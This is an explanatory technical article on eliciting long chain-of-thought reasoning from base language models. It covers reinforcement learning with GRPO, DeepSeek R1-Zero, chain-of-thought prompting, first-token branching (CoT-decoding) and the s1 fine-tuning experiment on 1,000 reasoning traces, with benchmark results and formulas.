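# Eliciting long reasoning from base models with prompts, steering or minimal fine-tuning

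## Base models, reasoning models and what it means to elicit reasoning

A reasoning model, which some papers call a "thinking model", is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, or series of intermediate steps, before it gives its answer. The chain can run to thousands of tokens and includes checks of earlier steps and returns from dead ends. Developers usually make these models by training a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Since early 2025, several research groups have obtained much of the same behaviour with far smaller interventions: a fixed opening word, about a thousand example solutions, one training problem, or a few vectors added to a model's internal activations. Researchers call this eliciting reasoning, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has,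 but they disagree about how well that description fits.

### How a base model produces text

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A base model, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has had only this training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books.

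To write, the model computes the probabilities, a decoding rule picks one token, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

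$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes these to about 73%, 23% and 4%. Many experiments also apply a "top-p" cut-off of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. At a temperature of 0.6, this would exclude the third token. Guo and colleagues use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 because greedy decoding made long answers more repetitive and made scores vary a lot between versions of a model.

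Once the model writes a token, this process never revises it. Every later token depends on that token, so one unusual word near the start can redirect a whole answer. A base model also may not answer a question. Given an exam question, it writes whatever might plausibly follow one on a web page, which could be a careful solution, a bare number or another question.

### What further training changes

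Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pretraining objective to pairs of prompts and desired responses, adjusting the model's parameters to make each token of the responses more probable. This turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions and follows requests. What the model learns depends on what the responses contain. Guo and colleagues point out that solutions written by people often leave out explicit reflection and verification, so a model that imitates them gets little practice in either.

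Distillation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses from a stronger model, called the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated by its reasoning model. The distilled version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics contest. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. The s1 experiment later tried distillation with 1,000 samples.

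Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no responses to imitate. The model writes its own answers to problems with a known solution, an automatic check marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

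$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)$$

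averaged over questions. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clipping limits how much a single update can gain by moving that ratio, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Under the first formula, when all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the group gives no signal about correctness. RLVR can therefore only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally. It might still teach the model something, because practice on easier problems may change the model enough that it occasionally solves harder ones, and training can then build on those successes.

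### From o1 to R1-Zero

The long chain of thought became the mark of a distinct class of model in September 2024, when the American company OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On AIME 2024, o1 had a pass@1 of 74.4%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Evaluators estimate it by sampling $k$ answers to each problem, taking the share that are correct, and averaging over problems:

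$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, through which, in its account, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one was failing. It showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, so outsiders could not study the raw reasoning.

DeepSeek's release in January 2025 was much more open. DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, in alternating stages of SFT and reinforcement learning, and a companion model, R1-Zero, without SFT. For R1-Zero, it took DeepSeek-V3-Base, gave it a short template asking it to reason before answering, and ran GRPO for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The reward depended only on whether the result was correct and whether the output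 followed the format.

Over this training, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the full R1's 79.8%. The answers also grew steadily longer, and a set of reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. In one example from partway through training, the model squared an equation twice, reached an unpromising fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", and restarted the derivation from the first line.

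Reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero no demonstrations of this behaviour, so it either came from the base model or emerged through trial and error. Guo and colleagues describe "self-evolution" and the model developing strategies autonomously, but they also conclude that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". Their account of the pretraining data supports the base-model explanation, because the data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written.

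To rule out reasoning copied from o1-style traces in the pretraining data, DeepSeek repeated the exercise with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning therefore does not need such traces, although the test does not show how much the model relied on ordinary human mathematics. The starting model also matters a lot. In DeepSeek's early attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

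### Two readings of what training adds

One view is that reinforcement learning creates reasoning skills. A base model's training data includes examples of people checking their work, but the model can't find and fix errors in its own unfinished solutions until it has been trained on millions of rewarded attempts. If this is right, a small intervention should make answers look more like reasoning (longer, with more uses of "wait") but improve accuracy little.

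On the other reading, reinforcement learning makes existing skills more likely to appear. Pretraining text contains corrections, second attempts and worked proofs, and the base model can already continue in any of these ways, but it rarely does so when given an exam question. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) state a version of this view in their title, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They also list possibilities that don't fit neatly into either reading, such as that reasoning models simply benefit from doing more computation per answer.

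The dispute is about the difference between what a model can do and what it is likely to do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model. The model's pass@1, the share of attempts that were correct, was 10%, and its pass@16, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts, was 30%. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Training that raised the 5% to 60% would greatly increase pass@1 on a problem the model could already solve.

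Saying that a base model "can do" something means very little without a limit on attempts. Plain sampling gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited tries a base model can write any proof. A model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one in 1.6% of cases with 16 attempts and in about 23% with 256.

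Small interventions can help show whether a base model already had the methods it uses to reason, because they add so little information. A single opening word cannot contain a method for solving number theory problems, so if it raises accuracy, the method was presumably in the model already. This inference is weaker for larger interventions, because a thousand complete solutions could plausibly teach the model something.

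### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments measure reasoning on three sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, such as finding how many clips someone sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems from a larger collection called MATH, graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. The AIME problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students.

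Guo and colleagues print a competition problem that gives a good idea of the harder end. Take $n$ positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17, and let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$$

The problem defines $S_n$ as the smallest possible value of $\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$, where the $a_k$ are positive numbers that add up to 17, and asks for the one $n$ that makes $S_n$ a whole number. Each term is the long side of a right-angled triangle with legs $2k-1$ and $a_k$. Laid end to end, these sides form a path that covers 17 units across and $1 + 3 + \dots + (2n-1) = n^2$ units up. The shortest such path is a straight line, so $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. If this equals a whole number $m$, then $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. Since 289 is $17^2$, the only usable factors are 1 and 289, which gives $n^2 = 144$ and $n = 12$. The arithmetic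 is easy with the geometric picture in place. In the printed reasoning trace, the model finds this picture early, but after reaching the formula for $S_n$ it goes back over its steps because the formula "seems too simplified", and only then continues.

By 2024 OpenAI considered GSM8K and MATH too easy to separate the best models, but base models still have plenty of room to improve on them. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B got about 69% on GSM8K and 61% on MATH-500, while reasoning models built on it got 96% or more on both.

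AIME has the opposite weakness of being small. Each year has two 15-problem exams, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of a year's score. On AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 16.67% with greedy decoding and 10.00% with sampling at temperature 0.6, a difference of two problems. A separate set of samples from the same model at the same temperature gave 12.50%. Differences of a few points on a single year of AIME therefore deserve little weight.

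### Gap recovered

To compare interventions, researchers ask how much of the distance between a base model and its reasoning counterpart each one covers. This is the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with intervention} - \text{base score}}{\text{reasoning-model score} - \text{base score}}$$

On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base had a pass@1 of 10.00%, and Zhang and colleagues' RLVR-trained version of it had 19.32%. Forcing the base model to start every response with one fixed word raised its pass@1 to 13.23%. That is roughly four more problems out of 120, and it closes about 35% of the gap (3.23 of 9.32 percentage points).

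The measure can fall below zero, when an intervention makes performance worse, and can exceed 100%. In Venhoff and colleagues' results it ranges from −8.5% to 107.4%. It is noisy when the gap is small, because it divides one difference by another. For example, Zhang and colleagues estimated a recovery of 87.7% for one intervention on 60 AIME problems, with a 95% interval from 64% to 121%. They also warn against adding the figures for different interventions, whose effects may overlap.

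The choice of reasoning model matters at least as much. A gain of 3.23 points closes 35% of the gap to a model that scores 19.32%. If reinforcement learning had been more effective and produced a model that scored 40%, the same fixed word would have closed only 11% of the gap. A high percentage can mean that the simple intervention works well, or that reinforcement learning did not improve the model very much.

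## Chain-of-thought prompting and decoding from alternative first tokens

Researchers were getting step-by-step solutions from pretrained models by changing the prompt about three years before DeepSeek released R1-Zero. In 2024, two Google DeepMind researchers left the prompt unchanged and changed only the first token of the answer, which gives cleaner evidence about what a base model can already do.

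### Worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

In 2022 the usual way to question a base model was few-shot prompting. The prompt contained several questions with their answers and then the new question, so that the most plausible continuation was another answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept this format but added the working to the example answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then tends to write out its working for the new question too.

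With eight of these examples, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 went from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models did not benefit, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. The small models' chains of thought were fluent but illogical, so the examples seem to help only models that are already fairly capable.

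Wei and colleagues also tested whether the working helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers. On Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, worked examples raised the GSM8K score from 6.5% to 14.3%. The score was 6.4% when a row of dots as long as the required equation replaced the working, and 6.1% when the working came after the answer. At least for this model, the content of the steps mattered, and they had to come before the answer.

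Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then appended a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to extract a number. On GSM8K this raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 12.5% to 43.0%, and the instruction-tuned GPT-3's from 10.4% to 40.7%.

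They also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, using the instruction-tuned GPT-3. Without any phrase, the model scored 17.7%. It scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 77.3% with the single word "First,", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!". "First," is an early example of the fixed opening cues later studied in base models.

These gains are hard to interpret because the model can also learn from the prompt. Wei and colleagues concede this for one of their toy tasks, joining the last letters of the words in a name, where the examples contain the complete procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new names. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write examples that worked, while a third wrote examples that led the model to solve the task perfectly. A score that depends this much on who wrote the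 prompt is a poor measure of what the model knew beforehand. Kojima's phrase is less open to this objection because it contains no arithmetic, but it is still an instruction to work in steps.

### Branching on the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed the instruction and the examples. They gave the model the question after "Q:", followed by "A:", because a base model without this format tends to continue the question. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding (CoT-decoding), then has four steps:

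1. Compute the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer and take the $k$ most probable candidates, normally 10.
2. Start a separate answer, or branch, from each candidate.
3. Continue each branch with greedy decoding.
4. Score each branch by how decisively the model chose its final answer, and keep the branch with the highest score.

The score for branch $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \Big( p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t}) - p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t}) \Big)$$

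where $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the most probable and second most probable tokens at position $t$, given everything before it in that branch. The sum runs only over the tokens of the final answer and ignores the working. Suppose the answer is 64 and the model writes it as two tokens. If it gave "6" a probability of 50% and its nearest rival 30%, and then gave "4" 90% and its rival 5%, the score would be (0.20 + 0.85) / 2, or about 0.53.

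One of Wang and Zhou's GSM8K problems shows why the score is useful. Kylar wants 16 glasses. One glass costs 5 dollars, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. Eight glasses at 5 dollars and eight at 3 dollars come to 64 dollars. These are five of the ten branches from PaLM-2 Large, a base model from Google, with the greedy answer numbered 0:

| Branch | What the model wrote | Answer | Score |
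|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the amount | 60 | 0.029 |
| 1 | Only the number | 60 | 0.058 |
| 2 | A sentence stating what Kylar needs to pay | 60 | 0.058 |
| 7 | A sentence starting with "If" and stating the price | 60 | 0.032 |
| 9 | A worked solution starting with "We can calculate" | 64 | 0.994 |

In branch 9, the model calculates a full price of 80 dollars for 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, then subtracts 16 dollars, which is 40% of the price of 8 glasses, to get 64. A majority vote would have chosen 60. The score selects branch 9, the only branch with intermediate steps, because once the model has written 80 − 16, almost no number other than 64 is a plausible continuation.

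Wang and Zhou read the top-scoring branch for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and found that 88 contained a chain of thought. On those 100 questions, greedy decoding got 44% right and CoT-decoding got 72%. Choosing the branch with the highest overall probability gave 37%, and adjusting that probability for length gave 51%. Since 88 branches contained reasoning and 72 answers were correct, the model must have reasoned to a confident wrong answer at least 16 times.

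A variant adds up the scores of all branches that reach the same answer. This makes the results more stable, but it can also pick a wrong answer. Wang and Zhou print all ten branches from the base model Mistral-7B for a question about the total number of apples when "I have 3 apples, my dad has 2 more apples than me". Two branches reach the correct answer, 8, through reasoning, with scores of 0.956 and 0.931. Several others give 5, mostly with low scores, but one writes 3 + 2 = 5 and scores 0.902. Choosing the single best branch gives 8. The printed scores add up to 1.97 for 5 and 1.89 for 8, so the variant would have chosen the wrong answer.

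Choosing one of ten branches adds at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information per problem, and the choice is based on the model's own probabilities. The model must therefore already have had the method for pricing discounted glasses.

### How much it improves accuracy

On the full GSM8K test set, CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. Wang and Zhou also tested year parity, a commonsense task in which the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on this task from 57% to 95%, because some branches include the birth year before the answer. Larger versions of PaLM-2 did no better on the task with greedy decoding, but their accuracy with CoT-decoding rose to nearly perfect.

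For Mistral-7B they ran both the base model and its instruction-tuned version:

| Task | Base, greedy | Base, CoT-decoding | Instruction-tuned, greedy | Instruction-tuned, CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| MultiArith | 14.3% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 66.5% |
| Year parity | 35.0% | 66.0% | 62.2% | 73.5% |

The instruction-tuned PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Branching closed 86% of the gap between the base and instruction-tuned models for PaLM-2 Large, and 71% for Mistral-7B. These figures favor the base model because they compare its ten branches with a single answer from the instruction-tuned model, which also improves with ten branches, as the table shows. The instruction-tuned model is also a much weaker reference than a reasoning model would be.

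The gain does not come only from trying ten answers. When Wang and Zhou drew ten answers by ordinary sampling and took a majority vote, PaLM-2 Large scored 40.6% and Mistral-7B 12.9%. The model is so likely to start with a direct answer that most random samples begin the same way, while branching forces them to begin differently.

CoT-decoding compares less favourably with prompting. On GSM8K, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% with a single answer when prompted with "Let's think step by step", against 63.2% with ten branches. Mistral-7B scored only 17.5% with the prompt and did better with branching. Combining the prompt with the summed version of CoT-decoding gave 87.0% for PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% for Mistral-7B. The prompt is the better starting point if the only goal is correct answers from a large base model. CoT-decoding is more interesting as a measurement, because it shows that the models could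 already reason without being prompted to.

Accuracy generally rose with $k$ in the base models, which suggests that correct reasoning often starts from a token ranked well below the most likely one. $k$ mattered less in the instruction-tuned models, where training had already moved most reasoning paths into the first few branches. Computation grows in proportion to $k$, so ten branches take about ten times as much as one answer. Wang and Zhou suggested fine-tuning the model on the paths that branching finds, and *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) builds a training method on the same branches and scores.

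### Tasks where branching finds little

Wang and Zhou tested PaLM-2 Large on synthetic puzzles of increasing difficulty to find the limits of the base model's ability. One puzzle asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each either flipped it or left it alone. Branching raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 53% to 57% with three and from 48% to 55% with four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They found correct chains among the branches when a problem took one or two steps, but the model began to struggle at three or more.

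In one coin problem, only the last of the three people flips the coin. The model lists all three actions correctly but then concludes that the coin is still heads up. On arithmetic expressions, it tends to calculate from left to right, so it gets 47 instead of 35 for 6 + 8 × 3 + 5. Branching still helped on these expressions, raising accuracy on the hardest set from 0% to 16%.

Wang and Zhou argue that the worked examples in other researchers' prompts play a "teaching" role on such puzzles. The examples spell out a procedure, such as restating the position after every step, and the model copies it. This partly answers the objection about prompts: examples mostly elicit reasoning on grade-school arithmetic but mostly teach it on unfamiliar puzzles. The distinction is still rough, because a correct path might exist at a first token ranked 50th or at a branching point later in the answer.

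### Why greedy decoding hides these paths

Wang and Zhou suggest that most questions in pretraining text are simple and have immediate answers, so the model answers a new question at once, as if it were easier than it is. The most probable first token then begins a bare answer, and greedy decoding has to follow it.

The first token's effect is hard to undo later. In the apples problem, once the model has written "5", branching at a later token rarely corrects the answer. Later branching works better on year parity, because the model can begin a sentence about the person and still bring in the birth year halfway through. Wang and Zhou did not search over branching points in general, which would take far more compute, and they did not test the explanation against the training data. The explanation fits the puzzle results, where reasoning paths become rarer as the tasks look less like ordinary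 text, but it remains a hypothesis.

### Finding the answer in the text

Computing the score requires locating the answer in each branch. For Mistral-7B, Wang and Zhou simply took the last number, or the last "even" or "odd". For PaLM-2, they appended "So the answer is" to each branch, let the model continue, and looked for the continuation's text earlier in the branch. They acknowledge that the score is less precise for open-ended questions. In free text, the second most probable token may be a synonym, so a small gap can reflect a choice of wording rather than uncertainty about the answer.

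Later work found that locating the answer is fragile even in arithmetic. In tests in *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), using the phrase "So the answer is:" instead of a rule to locate the answer often lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith towards the greedy baseline, and lowered it by 5 to 12 points on a sports task. *GCoT-Decoding* instead treats each branch as a reasoning trace followed by a separate answer, so that it can handle free-form questions. An earlier adaptation, *Dialogue Ontology Relation Extraction via Constrained Chain-of-Thought Decoding* (2024), handled responses with several answers, but only where the answers had a fixed structure.

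Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, applied branching to summaries, reading-comprehension questions and computer code. They reported a 48.8% improvement in pass@2 on code, although the programs resembled the reference solutions less closely. These results are weak evidence about base models because they used an instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and sampled within each branch instead of decoding greedily.

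### Short chains and long ones

In a typical example of the reasoning that CoT-decoding finds, the question is how many dozen eggs Claire eats in four weeks if she has a 3-egg omelette every morning. The model writes that a dozen is 12, that 3 eggs a day for four weeks is 84, and that 84 / 12 = 7. It never checks a step or tries another approach. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "long chain of thought" only for unusually long reasoning that also shows these behaviours. By that definition, the chains in Wang and Zhou's examples are short, and the one for the coin problem contains an error that a single check would have caught.

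Wang and Zhou's experiment could not have found chains of thought thousands of tokens long, because they limited PaLM-2 to 128 tokens per branch and the base Mistral-7B to 200 on the mathematics tasks. They also discarded responses that reached the limit, on the grounds that these were usually unfinished and repetitive. The results are good evidence that base models can reason in a few steps without prompting, but they don't show whether the same models can produce long reasoning with checks and backtracking.

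### Attempts to get long reasoning without training

Several groups have since tried to lengthen reasoning during generation. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) present a method inspired by Kojima's phrase and CoT-decoding. It detects when the model is likely to stop too early and inserts a fixed phrase to make it continue. Unlike Wang and Zhou's method, which intervenes only at the first token, it can intervene wherever an answer is about to end. They report substantial gains on a range of reasoning benchmarks.

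*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) aims directly at chains of thousands of tokens. Its method, ThinkLogit, uses a small model that has had reasoning training, the same small model before that training, and a large non-reasoning model. At each token it computes

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + (z_{\text{small, reasoning}} - z_{\text{small, base}})$$

where each $z$ is a model's set of raw scores for the next token. If reasoning training made the small model more likely to write "wait" at this point, the large model becomes more likely to write it too. The large model's parameters never change, which is the sense of "without training" in the title. The small model did need training, though, and it supplies a signal at every token. ThinkLogit is therefore much weaker evidence than CoT-decoding about what the large model would do alone. Other work stays within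 a single model, including the likelihood-guided resampling of Karan and Du (2026), which *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) lists beside CoT-decoding as a way to elicit reasoning by changing the decoding.

The most direct test would repeat the 2022 experiment with a few full reasoning traces in the prompt, to see whether a base model continues in the same style. There is little published evidence on this. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a similar test of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. The prompts contained either traditional worked examples or examples written by stronger models, including four by DeepSeek-R1. Neither kind made the models more accurate than they were without examples. Adding noise to the examples mostly did little harm, and the largest model did as well or slightly better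 when the examples were heavily corrupted. The likely explanation is that these models largely ignore the examples. In 2022, PaLM did far better on GSM8K when prompted to write out its steps, either with worked examples or just with "Let's think step by step". Newer models often write out their steps by default, so there is less left for an example to elicit. Accuracy scores also don't measure whether R1's examples made the answers longer or more reflective.

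According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, BOLT (Pang and colleagues, 2025) prompts an ordinary instruction-tuned model with a few example solutions to make it write long reasoning traces. A model is then fine-tuned on these traces and trained further with a reward model that favours good final answers. Pang and colleagues applied this method to models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and saw strong gains on several benchmarks, including MATH-500. No reasoning model acts as a teacher at any stage, which supports the view that a model can produce long reasoning without reasoning training. The support is limited because instruction tuning had already changed the model, and the reported gains come after two further stages of training.

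## The s1 experiment with 1,000 reasoning traces

Changing how a base model picks its tokens can bring out short chains of reasoning, but there is little evidence that it brings out long ones with checks and backtracking. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the least training needed to bring out these longer chains. They fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace from a stronger model, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

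The s1 experiment started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Muennighoff and colleagues sometimes call their base model, although it was already instruction-tuned. It scored 84.0% on MATH-500 before they fine-tuned it, while Venhoff and colleagues measured the version without instruction tuning at about 61%. If the two test set-ups are comparable, instruction tuning had already added about 23 points on that benchmark, and the 1,000 traces then added 9.

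### Choosing 1,000 questions from 59,029

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included 11,999 competition problems from MATH, 4,250 olympiad questions in seven subjects, 890 AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, some crosswords, and 182 questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in statistics. They sent every question to Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, and saved each reasoning trace and answer. They removed questions whose wording overlapped with the test problems.

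They then removed questions on which Google's API returned an error, leaving 54,116, and badly formatted ones, leaving 51,581. To remove easy questions, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt each one, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the answers, and discarded any question that either model solved, leaving 24,496.

They took 384 of the final 1,000 directly from sources they trusted. These were AIME problems and PhD-level science questions from a set called GPQA that Gemini had answered correctly, plus MATH problems that it had answered correctly with a trace of more than 5,600 tokens. For the others, they had Claude sort the questions into subject domains, picked a domain at random, and then picked a question within it with a probability proportional to

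$$2^{-r}$$

where $r$ is the rank of the question's trace by length, with the longest first. In a large domain, the longest trace had about a 50% chance of being the one drawn, the second longest 25%, and the tenth longest 0.1%. This assumes that harder problems need longer traces.

The resulting dataset, s1K, covers about 50 domains, including geometry (109 questions), number theory (98) and biology (41). The dataset contains 4.7 million tokens, about 4,700 per question. The 1,000 examples are only those used for fine-tuning. Selecting them required 59,029 traces and two Qwen models' attempts at tens of thousands of questions.

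### Training and results

The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model went through the 1,000 examples five times, in 315 update steps, and learned to predict the traces and answers but not the questions. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

When Muennighoff and colleagues limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of them, the model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0% and wrote about 20,700 tokens of reasoning per problem instead of about 7,000. They attribute this to the missing endings, because a model trained mostly on unfinished traces gets little practice in ending its reasoning and giving an answer.

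The table compares the resulting model, s1-32B, with three others. GPQA here means the "Diamond" subset of 198 questions, on which experts with PhDs in the relevant fields scored 69.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early version of o1.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
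| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | not public | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

These are s1-32B's scores when nothing controls how long it reasons. Appending "Wait" whenever it was about to stop raised the AIME score further, to 57%.

s1-32B beat o1-preview on both mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 17 points on GPQA, where factual knowledge of science matters more. It also came fairly close to its teacher, which scored 60.0% on AIME 2024. Measured against DeepSeek's distilled model, it recovered 51% of the gap on AIME and 83% on MATH-500 with one eight-hundredth of the examples. The AIME figure is shaky, though. A later table by Muennighoff and colleagues uses a different evaluation that puts DeepSeek's distilled model at 58.3% on the same exam, and against that score s1-32B recovered 74%.

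### What 30 problems can show

To test whether the careful selection mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same starting model on four other sets of traces: a random 1,000, a random 1,000 spread evenly across domains, the 1,000 longest, and the whole pool of about 59,000. They capped the reasoning at around 30,000 tokens for this comparison, so the s1K scores differ slightly from those above. The brackets give a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, for the difference from the s1K model.

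| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7% (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6% (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0% (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| Diverse 1,000 | 26.7% (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2% (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6% (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| Longest 1,000 | 33.3% (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4% (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6% (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8% (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1% (−6.6 to 8.6) |

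They calculated the intervals with a paired bootstrap. For AIME, they drew 30 problems at random from the set of 30, with repeats allowed, recomputed the difference between two models on that draw, and did this 10,000 times.

On AIME, the intervals support the claim that s1K is better than the random and diverse sets. The evidence that it is better than the longest traces is borderline, because that interval reaches zero. The model trained on the full pool solved one more AIME problem than the s1K model, but the interval runs from four fewer to six more, so a large gain from the extra data is still possible. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that 59,000 examples offer no substantial gain over 1,000, which seems right on MATH-500, where the interval is only about 2.5 points either way.

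Careful selection also seems to matter less than the AIME scores alone suggest. Training on any of these datasets, including the random one, raised the MATH-500 score from 84.0% to at least 90.4%. On GPQA, no dataset's score was distinguishable from s1K's. The benefit of selection appears mostly on AIME, the smallest benchmark, where training on the diverse 1,000 examples did not change the model's score.

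The intervals understate the true uncertainty because they cover only the choice of test problems. A model trained on another random 1,000 traces might have scored differently, and so might another run of the same model. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change significantly between runs even with greedy decoding and fixed random seeds. Two outputs would match for thousands of tokens, differ in one, and end in different answers. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a bootstrap over problems treats the recorded answers as fixed, so its intervals can be narrower than the variation between reruns. They did not test s1K, but the criticism applies to it.

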